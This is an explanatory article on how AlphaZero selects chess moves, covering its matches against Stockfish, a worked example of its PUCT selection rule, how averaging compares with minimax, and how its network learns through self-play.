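# How AlphaZero Chooses Its Moves, and What Chess Experts Have Read into Its Preferences

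## What is AlphaZero, and what did it achieve?

AlphaZero is a computer program that plays chess, Go and shogi (Japanese chess). It was developed by DeepMind, a London artificial-intelligence company owned by Google's parent, Alphabet. Silver, Hubert and colleagues first described it in a December 2017 preprint, *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm*, and gave the full account a year later in the journal *Science*, in *A general reinforcement learning algorithm that masters chess, shogi, and Go* (2018). The program started with the rules of each game and random moves. It learned by self-play, training on games against itself, and after four hours it was stronger at chess than an engine that people had spent years refining.

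### Some chess terms

Chess players measure the value of pieces in pawns. A knight or bishop is usually counted as three pawns, a rook as five and a queen as nine. The king has no assigned value because losing it loses the game. The total value of a side's pieces is its material. A player who deliberately gives up material, for example to attack, makes a sacrifice. A sacrifice often gains the initiative, which means the player makes threats that the opponent has to use moves to answer.

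Castling is a single move in which the king goes two squares towards a rook and the rook lands on the king's other side. Each player can castle only once, and most do it early to get the king out of the centre. A rook's pawn is a pawn on either edge of the board, so called because it starts in front of a rook.

Chess notation letters the board's columns a to h from White's left and numbers its rows 1 to 8 from White's side. The move 30.d5 means that White pushed a pawn to the square d5 on move 30. Any other piece gets a capital letter (K for king, Q queen, R rook, B bishop, N knight), and three dots mark a move by Black, so 29...Qf8 means that Black moved the queen to f8 on move 29. Both moves come from a game between AlphaZero and the engine Stockfish that Silver and colleagues use to illustrate how AlphaZero searches.

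### How a conventional engine works

A chess engine searches through the positions that the available moves could lead to. The search can rarely reach the end of the game, so the engine also needs an evaluation, which assigns a number to each position where the search stops.

Stockfish is a free, open-source engine, and its version 8 was AlphaZero's main opponent. It had a handcrafted evaluation: people decided what to count in a position, and a mixture of manual and automatic tuning set how much each item counted. Silver and colleagues describe the formula in their preprint. For a position *s* it is a plain weighted sum,

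v(s, w) = w₁φ₁(s) + w₂φ₂(s) + w₃φ₃(s) + …

where each φ is a feature of the position and each w is its weight. The features include material, mobility (how many squares a side's pieces can move to), king safety (how exposed the king is to attack), the structure of the pawns and the possession of both bishops. Suppose, with made-up weights, that a pawn counts 1 and the bishop pair 0.5. A side that is a pawn down but has the only bishop pair would then score −0.5, if nothing else differed. Engines traditionally report such scores in pawns, though since version 15.1 Stockfish has tied a score of +1 to the likelihood of winning.

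A sum like this can mislead in the middle of an exchange. If a queen has just taken a defended pawn, a count of material shows an extra pawn, even though the opponent can take the queen on the next move. Stockfish therefore plays out pending captures in a short extra search, called the quiescence search, before it applies the formula.

The main search uses minimax, which assumes that White plays for the highest score and Black for the lowest. A full minimax search would take far too long, and alpha-beta pruning is the standard way to shorten it without changing the answer. Suppose the search has found that White's move A leads to +0.3 against the best defence. It then turns to move B, and the first reply it tries for Black leads to −0.5. B is therefore worth at most −0.5 to White, which is worse than A, so the search can skip every other reply to B.

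The saving depends on trying good moves first, so Stockfish uses elaborate methods to order them. It also drops lines on less certain grounds. Because making a move is nearly always better than passing in chess, one rule cuts off lines where a side would stand too well for the opponent to allow, even after passing its turn. A hash table stores results for positions that the search may reach again by another route. Engines of this kind often also have an opening book (a stock of prepared first moves) and endgame tablebases, which give the perfect move once only six or so pieces remain.

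### What AlphaZero put in their place

AlphaZero has none of this machinery, and no one programmed it to count pawns or assess the king's position. A single neural network takes in the position and returns a policy prior and a value. The policy prior is a probability for each move before any search. The value is an estimate of the game's result on a scale from −1 for a loss through 0 for a draw to +1 for a win.

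Instead of alpha-beta search, AlphaZero uses Monte Carlo tree search (MCTS), which builds a tree of possible moves one position at a time and concentrates on moves that look promising. The name "Monte Carlo" comes from older programs that judged a position by playing random games from it to the end. AlphaZero uses its network's value for the position instead. MCTS was an odd choice for chess in 2017 because, as Silver and colleagues acknowledge, earlier chess programs with traditional MCTS had been much weaker than those with alpha-beta search.

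AlphaZero started with almost no information beyond the rules. The preprint lists the exceptions, none of which is advice on how to play well: the layout of the network's inputs and outputs matches the grid of the board, the typical number of legal moves sets the amount of random exploration during training, and chess and shogi games that run past a maximum length count as draws.

### From AlphaGo to AlphaZero

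AlphaZero grew out of DeepMind's work on Go. Its first Go program, AlphaGo, beat the European champion Fan Hui 5–0 in October 2015 and Lee Sedol, the winner of 18 world titles, 4–1 in March 2016 (DeepMind, *AlphaGo*). AlphaGo used one network to choose moves, which began by imitating human experts, and another to predict the winner. It also played fast games to the end as a second way of judging positions. *Mastering the Game of Go without Human Knowledge* (Silver, Schrittwieser and colleagues, 2017) introduced AlphaGo Zero, which learned without human games, merged the two networks and dropped the fast playouts. After three days of training, it beat the version that had defeated Lee by 100 games to 0. Silver and Hassabis attribute this mainly to the new way of learning (*AlphaGo Zero*, 2017). AlphaZero then removed the features specific to Go. AlphaGo Zero had estimated the probability of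 winning, which is enough in a game without draws, whereas AlphaZero estimates the expected result. AlphaZero also no longer exploits the fact that a Go board looks the same when turned or reflected. Hassabis describes the outcome as a system for any two-player game of perfect information, in which neither side has anything hidden (*From games to biology and beyond*, 2026). Each game still needs its own training run and its own network.

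### The matches of 2018

The definitive results are those published in *Science*. In the main matches, each program had three hours per game plus 15 seconds per move. AlphaZero played 1,000 chess games against Stockfish 8, winning 155, losing 6 and drawing 839. It also won 91.2% of its shogi games against Elmo, the 2017 Computer Shogi Association champion, and 61% of its Go games against AlphaGo Zero.

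In Go, AlphaZero's opponent was a version of AlphaGo Zero that had trained for three days. A larger version that trained for 40 days was stronger, so DeepMind's announcement, *AlphaZero* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2018), overstates the opponent's strength by calling it the strongest Go player known.

AlphaZero won 155 of the chess games, lost 6 and drew the rest, about five in six. With a point for a win and half a point for a draw, the score was 574.5 to 425.5, the figure given in *AlphaZero really is that good* (McGourty, 2018). That is 57% of the points, or a lead of roughly 50 points on Elo, the rating scale on which a 200-point lead corresponds to scoring about 75%. AlphaZero was clearly the better player, but its lead looks much larger if one counts only wins and losses.

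Engine programmers were at least as surprised by how little AlphaZero searched. It looked at about 60,000 positions a second, compared with 60 million for Stockfish and 25 million for Elmo.

### Was the contest fair?

By then chess players had been arguing about AlphaZero for a year. The 2017 preprint had reported that AlphaZero played 100 games against Stockfish 8, winning 28, drawing 72 and losing none. Doggers's *AlphaZero Chess* (2017) included a long complaint from Tord Romstad, one of Stockfish's original developers. Romstad objected that a fixed minute per move made Stockfish's time management useless, although its programmers had put much work into having it spend longer on critical moves. He also complained that the Stockfish version was a year old and ran on more search threads than anyone had tested properly, with a hash table far too small for that number.

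The grandmaster Hikaru Nakamura also objected to the match, telling Doggers that AlphaZero had in effect run on a supercomputer and Stockfish on a laptop. In Klein (2017), *Google's AlphaZero Destroys Stockfish In 100-Game Match*, Nakamura called the match "dishonest" because Stockfish had no opening book, though he expected that AlphaZero would still have won, by a smaller margin, if Stockfish had used one.

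DeepMind played the match again under different conditions:

| | 2017 | 2018 |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Games | 100 | 1,000 |
| Thinking time | 1 minute a move | 3 hours a game, plus 15 seconds a move |
| Stockfish's search threads | 64 | 44, on 44 processor cores |
| Stockfish's hash table | 1 GB | 32 GB |
| AlphaZero's wins, draws, losses | 28, 72, 0 | 155, 839, 6 |
| AlphaZero's share of the points | 64% | 57% |

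Stockfish could now budget its own time. According to the Chess Programming Wiki's *AlphaZero*, Stockfish used the settings from the 2016 final of the Top Chess Engine Championship, which it had won, and these included endgame tablebases. AlphaZero also played two extra matches to address earlier complaints about Stockfish's old version and its opening book. The first was against the newest development version, from January 2018, and the second was against a variant with a strong opening book. AlphaZero won both. The book did help Stockfish, and Pete (2018) notes in *AlphaZero Crushes Stockfish In New 1,000-Game Match* that Stockfish at last won a substantial number of games with White. AlphaZero lost some of those games because DeepMind had added a little randomness to its opening moves to avoid playing the same game twice.

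Romstad had also predicted that normal conditions would bring many more draws, and he seems to have been right. The share of draws rose from 72% to 84%. The settings may not fully explain the increase, because AlphaZero had also changed and both programs had longer to think. AlphaZero won both matches, but the first probably exaggerated its advantage.

Whether the match hardware was fair was never entirely settled. AlphaZero ran on four of Google's tensor processing units (TPUs), chips made for neural networks, which Stockfish cannot use. Silver and colleagues answer that each program ran on the hardware it was designed for, and that one of these TPUs is about as fast as a Titan V, a high-end graphics card. ChessBase's *Full AlphaZero paper is published* (2018) adds that a $1,200 card performed almost as well. Calling the hardware AlphaZero played on a "supercomputer" is therefore a stretch,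 although its training used thousands of TPUs.

The games at unequal time are better evidence. AlphaZero still won with a tenth of Stockfish's thinking time, and Stockfish came out ahead only when AlphaZero had a thirtieth. Cutting a program's time to a tenth has roughly the same effect as running it on a machine ten times slower, so a moderate hardware advantage cannot explain the result. But Stockfish 8 might well have won if AlphaZero had run on an ordinary processor without a graphics card, where a large neural network may be far more than ten times slower.

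Stockfish has since dropped its handcrafted evaluation, in version 16.1 in 2024, and now evaluates positions with neural networks alone. The current Stockfish, version 19, regularly wins the engine championships. Its developers train its network on positions they have rescored with a network from Leela, an open-source project that set out to reproduce AlphaZero.

### Why its preferences are a puzzle

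Stockfish 8's evaluation of a position can be broken down into separate terms, so anyone who wonders why it prefers a move can look up how much of the score came from king safety and how much from material. AlphaZero outputs a move, some probabilities and a value. The value is a single number from a network with millions of parameters, none of them labelled with a chess concept such as mobility. Silver and colleagues are cautious even about why AlphaZero plays so well with so little search, writing that it "may compensate" by concentrating on the most promising lines. McGourty took that "may" to mean that the program was still something of a black box to the people who built it.

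Strong players have tried to explain AlphaZero's preferences. Former world champion Garry Kasparov wrote, in an editorial quoted by ChessBase, that AlphaZero "prioritizes piece activity over material", but also that "explainability is still an issue". When AlphaZero gives up a pawn and wins forty moves later, a grandmaster can say what advantage the sacrifice seems to have brought, but the program produces no explanation to check this against. People have to infer its preferences from its games, its numerical evaluations of positions, or the activity inside its neural network.

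## How does the search choose a move?

An apparent preference in AlphaZero's games could come from the neural network, which evaluates positions, or from the search, which selects the positions for the network to evaluate. The search is much easier to explain. Silver and colleagues published pseudocode for it in the supplement to their *Science* paper, and it takes up fewer than a hundred lines in the copy that the programmer erenon posted online as *Pseudo code of Alpha Zero* (2018).

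### One simulation

In the search tree, the position on the board is the root, each branch is a move, and each branch leads to another position. AlphaZero grows the tree by running simulations, and each simulation normally adds one position, in four steps:

1. Selection. Starting at the root, the program picks a move, then a reply, then a move after that, always taking the one with the highest selection score (defined below). It stops when it reaches a position that is new to the tree.
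2. Expansion. The program adds the new position and lists its legal moves, each with a visit count of zero.
3. Evaluation. The network processes the new position once and returns a policy prior for each move and a value for the position. If the game has ended there, the program uses the actual result instead.
4. Backup. The program takes the value back along the path to the root. Every position on the path gains one visit and adds the value to a running total, which gives an average.

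AlphaZero's search uses expected scores, which run from 0 for a certain loss to 1 for a certain win. It converts a network value *v* between −1 and +1 to an expected score of (*v* + 1)/2. Since one player's gain is the other's loss, the search subtracts the score from 1 at each step of the backup, so 0.6 for White becomes 0.4 for Black.

*Game Changer* (Sadler and Regan, 2019), written with DeepMind's help, illustrates how a search from the starting position might begin. The first simulation tries 1.d4, and the network gives White an expected score of 56.8%. The second goes a move deeper, to 1.d4 Nf6, which the network scores at 43.1% for Black and therefore 56.9% for White. The third tries 1.Nf3 instead. Six of the first seven simulations go through 1.d4, and their scores average 56.85% for White. That average is now AlphaZero's estimate for 1.d4, and the next simulation through 1.d4 will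 change it slightly.

Thore Graepel, one of AlphaZero's developers, told Sadler and Regan that the network's priors reduce the breadth of the search, because most moves get little attention, and that its values reduce the depth, because the program can evaluate a position long before the game ends. Any search that stops early risks missing what happens just after it stops, a problem programmers call the horizon effect. Mackenzie argues in *How AlphaZero Wins* that this hurt Stockfish badly in the match, because it could not detect events 20 to 25 moves ahead. AlphaZero's search has a horizon too, but it has the advantage of a network that has learned from millions of finished games how such positions tend to turn out.

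In training, AlphaZero runs 800 simulations for each move. In matches, it searches about 60,000 positions a second, or more than three million a minute. Matthew Lai, a DeepMind engineer who worked on AlphaZero, explained in *Alphazero news* (2018), a thread on the computer-chess forum TalkChess, that after each move the program normally keeps the part of the tree that is still relevant for the next search.

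### The selection score

At each position in the tree, the program computes a score for every legal move *a* and follows the move with the highest:

score(a) = Q(a) + C × P(a) × √N / (1 + n(a))

The symbols have the following meanings:

- Q(a) is the average expected score of all the simulations that have gone through the move, from the point of view of the player choosing it. For a move with no visits, Q(a) is 0.
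- P(a) is the move's policy prior.
- n(a) is the move's visit count.
- N is the visit count of the position in which the player is choosing.
- C sets how much weight exploration gets. It is 1.25 + ln((N + 19,653) / 19,652), where ln is the natural logarithm.

Taken literally, the pseudocode looks up Q(a) from the opponent's side, so it would pick the moves that are best for the opponent. This must be a mistake in the published version, since a program that played this way would lose.

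Everything after the plus sign is an exploration bonus. It is large for moves to which the network initially gives a high probability, and it shrinks as a move collects visits. When a simulation goes through a different move, N rises and n(a) does not, so the bonus slowly grows for a move that is passed over. Dwarkesh's study notes on a lecture, *Eric Jang*, explain that the bonus matters most at the beginning because the bottom of the fraction grows in step with the move's visits, while the top grows only with the square root of the total. After many visits, a move's score is almost entirely its average.

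C hardly changes in a short search, rising from 1.25 at the start to 1.29 after 800 simulations, but it reaches about 1.95 after 20,000 and 5.2 after a million. Lai confirmed in *Alphazero news* that AlphaZero used the same settings in matches as in training. The developers of the open-source engine Leela had kept C fixed and hadn't known that AlphaZero's grew. They wrote in Leela Chess Zero's *AlphaZero paper, and Lc0 v0.19.1* (2018) that in long searches Leela usually got stuck on one move and never switched, and that the fixed constant seemed to be the cause.

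Leela's developers had also misread the scale. The 2017 preprint gives results from −1 to +1, and Leela's search used that range. Lai explained that AlphaZero's search uses 0 to 1 and that only the training uses −1 to +1. The search formula adds a bonus to an average. On a scale twice as wide, the averages differ by twice as much, so the bonus has to double to have the same effect. Leela's developers therefore give the AlphaZero setting as 2.5 in their own units.

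An unvisited move starts with the value of a loss, so its first visit depends entirely on the bonus. If the best of the other moves scores about 0.8, the formula implies that a move with a prior of 10% gets its first visit after about 40 simulations. A move with a prior of 1% gets one after more than 3,000, and a move with a prior of 0.07% after more than 120,000, or about two seconds at AlphaZero's match speed. The search never rules out a legal move for good, but the network's prior very strongly influences which moves it examines early on.

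### AlphaZero's 30th move in "Exactly how to attack"

Both the *Science* paper and *Game Changer* illustrate the search with the same position. It comes from a game Sadler and Regan call "Exactly how to attack", in which AlphaZero played White against Stockfish 8. AlphaZero had sacrificed two pawns in front of Black's king and was trying to open the centre so that its two bishops could join the attack. Stockfish had just played 29...Qf8.

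Black's knight on f6 is attacking White's bishop on e4, so the obvious response is to move the bishop. The network assigns a combined prior probability of 58% to the four moves that retreat the bishop along a diagonal, including 29.77% to 30.Bd3. It assigns 10.21% to the pawn move 30.d5, which leaves the bishop where it is and opens a diagonal for White's other bishop towards Black's king.

Lai gave Sadler and Regan the search tree at several stages, beginning with one labelled "64 nodes". That stage lists 19 moves with their priors, average scores and shares of the visits. The shares fit a total of 67 simulations rather than 64. For example, 30.Bd3 has 19.4% of the visits (13 out of 67) and 30.d5 has 7.5% (5 out of 67).

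With N = 67, C is 1.2535 and √N is 8.185, so C × √N is 10.26. For 30.Bd3 the score is

0.601 + 10.26 × 0.2977 / 14 = 0.601 + 0.218 = 0.819

and for 30.d5 it is

0.871 + 10.26 × 0.1021 / 6 = 0.871 + 0.175 = 1.046

The same calculation for some of the other moves gives:

| Move | Prior | Visits | Average score | Bonus | Selection score |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 30.d5 | 10.21% | 5 | 0.871 | 0.175 | 1.046 |
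| 30.c6 | 16.15% | 7 | 0.773 | 0.207 | 0.980 |
| 30.Qd2 | 3.50% | 2 | 0.726 | 0.120 | 0.846 |
| 30.Bf3 | 18.82% | 9 | 0.645 | 0.193 | 0.838 |
| 30.Bd3 | 29.77% | 13 | 0.601 | 0.218 | 0.819 |
| 30.Kb1 | 0.07% | 2 | 0.570 | 0.002 | 0.572 |

The next simulation therefore goes to 30.d5. 30.Bd3 still has the biggest bonus in the table, despite its 13 visits, because its prior is so high. But its average is 0.27 lower than 30.d5's, and the bonus no longer makes up the difference. (A selection score can be above 1 because it only ranks the moves and is not a probability.)

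If the averages stayed as they are, 30.d5 would get the next four simulations. Its bonus would then have dropped to about 0.11, and 30.c6 would get one. After about a dozen more simulations in all, 30.d5 would have overtaken 30.Bd3 as the most visited move. But the averages change as the search continues. The 0.871 is based on only five visits, and the main purpose of giving 30.d5 more simulations is to find out whether its average stays that high.

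The real search took longer to settle on a move. Silver and colleagues show the ten most visited positions in the tree after 100 simulations, 1,000, and so on up to a million, which AlphaZero reaches in about 17 seconds. According to their caption, AlphaZero considers 30.c6 before eventually playing 30.d5.

AlphaZero plays the move with the most visits, even if another has a higher average. If forced to move after 67 simulations, it would have played 30.Bd3, although 16 of the other 18 moves listed had better averages. It goes by visits because the average of a rarely visited move is unreliable. A move builds up a large visit count only if it keeps scoring well while the search looks for replies to it. With enough time the two measures usually agree, because the search keeps sending simulations to the move with the best average.

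The published rule does not explain every visit in the tree. Fifteen of the 19 moves have priors below 5%, and under the rule none of them should have been visited after only 67 simulations. But 30.Kb1, with a prior of 0.07%, has two visits. Lai mentions in the forum thread that AlphaZero can add random noise to the priors at the root, which would help some unlikely moves. AlphaZero also runs many simulations at once, so it has to choose where to send some of them before it has the results of others. These two factors may be enough to explain the extra visits, or the tree may come from a version with different settings. The selection scores above were calculated by applying the published rule to the published numbers, and the program may not have followed exactly that order.

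### Averaging instead of minimax

The tree gives White an overall expected score of 0.657 in this position, but no single move has that score. The best move has 0.871, which is the number a minimax engine would report.

AlphaZero's figure is an average over every simulation, including those that went through poor moves. Weighting the values of the 19 listed moves by their visits gives 0.667. The printed tree omits moves that account for 7 of the 67 simulations. If those simulations averaged about 0.57, which is plausible for moves left off the list, the overall average would match AlphaZero's 0.657.

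An expected score also doesn't show how much of it comes from wins and how much from draws. Sadler and Regan point out that 65.7% could mean that White wins 65.7% of the time and loses the rest, or that White wins 31.4%, draws 68.6% and never loses. According to Leela Chess Zero's *Alphazero Primer*, Leela's developers have since changed their own program's network to give separate figures for a win, a draw and a loss.

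The gap between 0.657 and 0.871 is wide mostly because the search had barely begun. If all the averages stayed at their values after 67 simulations, the selection rule would give 30.d5 about 97% of the first million visits, and the average at the root would rise to 0.866, close to the minimax value. So a long search by AlphaZero comes close to minimax near the root, where the visit counts are huge. Further out, most positions have only a few visits, so averaging gives noticeably different results from minimax.

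Silver and colleagues explain in the preprint why averaging might suit a neural network. A network can represent much subtler judgements than a weighted sum of features, but it also makes odd mistakes about particular positions. When the search averages over many positions, these mistakes tend to cancel out. Minimax instead selects the most extreme scores, so it tends to pick the positions the network has misjudged most, and carries those errors up to the root.

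Suppose a position has ten moves, each really worth 0.50, and the network's estimates are typically off by 0.10 in either direction. The highest of the ten estimates will be about 0.65 on average, so minimax will rate the position as good for the player to move. The mean of the ten will typically be within about 0.03 of the true value.

Averaging cancels errors only if they are more or less independent. If the network overrates a whole kind of position, averaging over many positions of that kind will not help. A neural network can also play well without averaging. Silver and colleagues noted in their preprint that no alpha-beta program with a neural network had been able to compete with the faster handcrafted engines, but in 2020 Stockfish added a small network to its alpha-beta search and became considerably stronger. Averaging suited AlphaZero's large, slow network, but Silver and colleagues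 seem right to have written only that it "may" be what allowed the network and the search to work together.

Sadler and Regan suspect that averaging also affects AlphaZero's style, because it favours positions with many good continuations over positions that depend on a single line.

### Search traps

Averaging works badly when only one reply matters, which happens often in chess. A move that looks excellent against thirty replies is still bad if it loses to the thirty-first, because the opponent needs only one good answer. The preprint cites Raghuram Ramanujan, Ashish Sabharwal and Bart Selman on the weakness of earlier Monte Carlo chess programs. These researchers call a position a search trap if the opponent can force a win from it within a few moves.

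AlphaZero has some protection because it uses the selection rule for both players. On Black's turns in the tree, the simulations go to the replies that are good for Black, so a strong reply soon dominates the average once the search has found it. How long the search takes to find it depends on the prior.

Suppose White has a move that leads to an expected score of 0.8 after every reply except one, and that one leaves White with 0.1. With the published settings, and if the network sees the strength of the reply as soon as it evaluates it, the search needs the following number of simulations through White's move before it first tries the refutation:

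| Prior of the refuting reply | Simulations before its first visit |
| --- | --- |
| 10% | fewer than 20 |
| 1% | about 400 |
| 0.1% | about 14,000 |

If every simulation goes through this move, 14,000 of them take only a quarter of a second. But a position deep in the tree may get only a few hundred simulations in the whole search, and then the search will never try a reply with a prior of 0.1%. An alpha-beta engine is less likely to miss a good reply this way because it searches many more positions and does not depend on a learned prior for each move, although its own pruning rules can also make it skip one.

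The average also falls slowly after the search finds a refutation. Suppose the refutation had a prior of 1% and the search found it after 400 simulations that each scored White's move at 0.8. Almost all later simulations will follow the refutation and give White 0.1, but the average will still include the 400 earlier scores. If White's next-best move is worth 0.6, the losing move will keep the higher average for another 160 simulations. A minimax search would lower the losing move's score to 0.1 immediately.

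Some evidence suggests this weakness occurs in practice, but none of it separates the effect of the search from that of the network. *ELF OpenGo* (2019), an open reimplementation of AlphaZero for Go, reports that its program learned "ladders" slowly and never fully mastered them. In a ladder, one player keeps threatening to capture a group of stones and the other keeps escaping by a single move, often right across the board. Whether the ladder works may depend on one stone far away, so the player has to work out a long sequence of moves in which almost every alternative is irrelevant. That is hard for a search that divides its effort according to initial estimates of each move, but it is also hard for the network.

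Someone in the TalkChess thread posted a game that AlphaZero lost to Stockfish in 22 moves. The first eight moves came from a set opening, in which AlphaZero, playing Black, won a pawn but fell behind in bringing out its pieces. Its king never left the centre. Another forum member thought the published games as a whole showed that AlphaZero was weaker than Stockfish at tactics. That may be right, but this game is poor evidence for it, because AlphaZero may have been in trouble before it chose a move of its own. Silver and colleagues note that both programs rated many of the set openings as unbalanced and that both lost more games from them.

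### Why the method is called Monte Carlo

A Monte Carlo method, named after the casino, estimates a quantity by random sampling. The name fitted the first programs to use this kind of search, which evaluated a position by playing random games from it. If White won 60 out of 100, the program scored the position at 0.60 for White, give or take about 0.05. The search had its first successes in Go, around 2005, according to *alpha zero*, part of the documentation of OpenSpiel, a software library for research on games. Go suited this approach because nobody had managed to write a good evaluation function for it.

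These programs already had the four steps that AlphaZero uses. A lecture from a course at Charles University in Prague, ÚFAL's *NPFL139, Lecture 11*, describes the random game as the "Monte Carlo" part of the algorithm. It also gives the selection rule that many of the programs used, called UCT:

score(a) = Q(a) + c × √(ln N / n(a))

where *c* is a constant. This rule has no prior. A move with no visits has an infinite bonus, because n(a) is zero, so the program has to try every legal move once before it can try any of them again. A chess position often has more than 30 legal moves, and the same happens at every position further down, so a search of this kind spends much of its time on moves that no decent player would consider. AlphaZero's rule is a version of UCT with the prior built in, and programmers call it PUCT, with the P for "predictor".

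Random games are also a worse guide in chess than in Go. If White's queen is under attack, a strong opponent will take it, but one who moves at random will usually do something else, so the position will look much better for White than it is. This helps explain why Monte Carlo programs had done so badly at chess before AlphaZero.

DeepMind dropped random playouts in stages. Silver (2016), the original paper on AlphaGo, reports that AlphaGo's networks could, without any search, match programs that simulated thousands of random games per move. AlphaGo still used playouts, and DeepMind did not remove them until AlphaGo Zero. Lai told Sadler and Regan that AlphaZero's value network is so good that playouts would add nothing. Silver and colleagues write that a search consists of "simulated games of self-play", by which they mean paths from the root to a new position, and these normally stop long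 before the end of the game.

AlphaZero uses randomness in training, which requires a wide variety of positions. For the first 30 half-moves of each training game (15 by each side), it picks its move at random, favoring moves with more visits. It also mixes noise into the priors at the root, with a weight of 25%. A setting called α controls how the noise is spread over the moves, and *Hyperparameter Choice as Search Bias* describes the choice of α as a trade-off between searching widely and searching deeply. For chess, α is 0.3, so most of the noise goes to a few moves and boosts their priors substantially.

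In a match, by contrast, AlphaZero normally plays the most visited move. It can still play different moves in the same position, because the simulations run in parallel and do not always finish in the same order, which can change the choice when the decision is close. DeepMind made a deliberate exception in some of the games against Stockfish by adding randomness to the opening. For the first 30 half-moves of those games (15 moves by each side), AlphaZero chose at random among the moves whose expected score was within 0.01 of the best. If the best move had an expected score of 0.80, for instance, AlphaZero could choose a move at 0.79 but not one at 0.78. This rule no longer applied by move 30 of "Exactly how to attack".

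## How does the network learn to judge a position?

At the start of training, the network's parameters are random, so its policy priors and values are useless. Both improve because AlphaZero plays millions of games against itself and repeatedly adjusts the network to fit them. These games also determine what the value means.

### What the network takes in

The network receives a position as 119 planes, each an 8×8 grid of numbers. Twelve planes show the pieces, one for each type of piece on each side. The plane for a player's own rooks has a 1 on every square those rooks occupy and a 0 elsewhere. Two more planes record repetitions, because a position that occurs three times is a draw. The network gets these 14 planes for the current position and the seven before it, which makes 112. Each of the remaining seven planes repeats a single number across the board. These numbers give the colour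 of the player to move, the move count, the four castling rights, and the number of moves without a capture or pawn move, since 50 such moves in a row also make a draw. The program always turns the board to face the player to move.

None of these planes measures mobility or king safety. By contrast, the input to Giraffe, an earlier chess program by Matthew Lai, included mobility maps and maps of the weakest attacker and defender of each square, according to Silver and colleagues. If AlphaZero's network represents anything like king mobility, it learned to do so in training from the positions of the pieces.

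### The residual network and its two outputs

AlphaZero uses a residual network, a design from image recognition. *Learning to Play* (2026), a textbook on reinforcement learning in games, gives its size as 20 blocks. The network keeps a list of numbers for every square. Each block calculates a correction to a square's list from the lists of that square and its neighbours, then adds it to the list it received. A deep network is easier to train when each block only has to learn a correction.

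Each block contains two such steps, and each step carries information one square, so a rook on a1 can affect the numbers for a8 only after about four blocks. Silver and colleagues used this design for chess, though they acknowledge that it suits Go better than chess, where a queen can cross the whole board in one move.

After the last block come the two outputs. The value is a single number. The policy output has 73 planes, which cover every way of leaving each of the 64 squares:

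- 56 planes for moves in a straight line, in eight directions and over one to seven squares
- 8 planes for knight moves
- 9 planes for promoting a pawn to something other than a queen

That makes 64 × 73 = 4,672 possible moves. The move 30.d5 from "Exactly how to attack" is the entry for the square d4 and the plane "one square forward". Most of the 4,672 moves are illegal in any given position, so the program sets their probabilities to zero and scales up the rest so that they add up to 1.

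The two outputs share the same blocks, so learning to predict moves can also change the network's evaluations, and vice versa.

### The loss function

Each position from a self-play game comes with two targets. One is the result of the game, *z*, which is +1, 0 or −1 for the player to move. The other is π, the share of the search's visits that went to each move. Training adjusts the network's parameters θ to reduce

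loss = (z − v)² − Σ π(a) log p(a) + c‖θ‖²

where *v* is the network's value, *p(a)* is its prior for the move *a*, and the sum runs over all moves.

The first term pulls the value towards the result, and because the error is squared, the value becomes an estimate of the average result. If the value was 0.2, the term is 0.64 after a win, 0.04 after a draw and 1.44 after a loss. Suppose the network has to give many positions the same value, and the player to move wins 40% of the games, draws 50% and loses 10%. The average squared error is smallest if that value is 0.4 − 0.1 = 0.3, which is an expected score of 0.65.

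A game's result is a crude label for any one of its positions. If a player reaches a winning position but loses because of a blunder thirty moves later, the winning position is still labeled a loss for that player. These errors average out only because there are so many games.

The second term is smallest when each move's prior equals its share of the visits, so training pulls the priors towards those shares. The pull on each prior is proportional to the gap between the two. In "Exactly how to attack", 30.d5 had a prior of only 10%, but a long search gave it most of the visits. If a position like this came up in training, the network would learn to give the move a higher prior, and later searches would explore it sooner.

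The third term is a small penalty on large parameters. It discourages the network from fitting quirks of particular games.

### Nine hours of self-play

Silver and colleagues report the following figures for chess:

| | |
| --- | --- |
| Simulations per move | 800, in about 40 milliseconds |
| Self-play games | 44 million |
| Training steps | 700,000 |
| Positions per step | 4,096 |
| Duration | about 9 hours |
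| Chips playing the games | 5,000 first-generation TPUs |
| Chips training the network | second-generation TPUs, 64 in the preprint and 16 in *Science* |

If each of the 5,000 TPUs played one move every 40 milliseconds, together they made about 4 billion moves in nine hours. That is about 92 half-moves per game, a plausible length. The 700,000 training steps used about 2.9 billion positions, so the network probably trained on most positions once or not at all, and it can't have learned chess by memorising them.

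One TPU would have needed about five years to play these games. *Search-contempt* (Joshi, 2025) puts the cost of AlphaZero's training in the tens of millions of dollars. This seems far too high for a single run, since each TPU hour would have had to cost more than $200.

The newest version of the network always plays both sides. AlphaGo Zero, by contrast, replaced the network that generated its games only when a new one beat it by a margin of 55%. Random early moves and noise in the prior move probabilities at the root of the search keep the games varied. The noise setting α is lower in shogi (0.15) and Go (0.03) than in chess because those games have more legal moves.

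Silver and colleagues also repeated the training and got similar performance every time. This is good evidence that the method reliably produces a strong player, but not that every run produces the same style, because two equally strong players can prefer different positions.

### Why the loop improves

In each position, the network first estimates how promising each move is, and the search then checks those estimates. *Engineering Efficient Self-Play Chess* (2026) describes how the search may find that a promising move allows a strong reply, or that a less obvious one leads to better positions. The visit counts reflect these findings, and the network learns to predict the counts without searching. The next search starts from better priors and values. This loop can start from random play because the program scores finished games by the rules, so even the first searches have correct results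 wherever they reach the end of a game.

This depends on the search choosing moves better than the raw network does. Researchers call a change of policy an improvement if it raises the expected result. For a single position, the test is whether

Σ π(a) q(a) ≥ Σ p(a) q(a)

where q(a) is the expected score after the move *a*.

AlphaZero's designers chose the selection rule by hand, and they did not derive it from this test. Grill, Altché and colleagues (2020), in *Monte-Carlo tree search as regularized policy optimization*, showed that it comes close to solving a well-defined problem. They consider the distribution *y* over the moves that maximises

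Σ y(a) Q(a) − λ KL(p, y)

The first part rewards moves with a high average score in the search. KL(p, y) is the Kullback–Leibler divergence, which is zero when *y* equals the priors and grows as the two move apart. The weight λ is C√N / (M + N), where C is the exploration factor from the selection rule, N is the number of visits and M is the number of legal moves. It shrinks roughly as 1/√N, so the priors matter less and less as the search goes on. The exact solution is

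y(a) = λ p(a) / (α − Q(a))

where α (not the noise setting) is the number that makes the probabilities add up to 1.

Suppose a position has three legal moves, and their average scores do not change during the search. With AlphaZero's settings, the formula gives these probabilities:

| Move | Average score | Prior | After 50 simulations | After 800 simulations |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| A | 0.5 | 60% | 41% | 13% |
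| B | 0.5 | 30% | 21% | 7% |
| C | 0.7 | 10% | 38% | 80% |
| Expected score of the whole distribution | | 0.52 | 0.58 | 0.66 |

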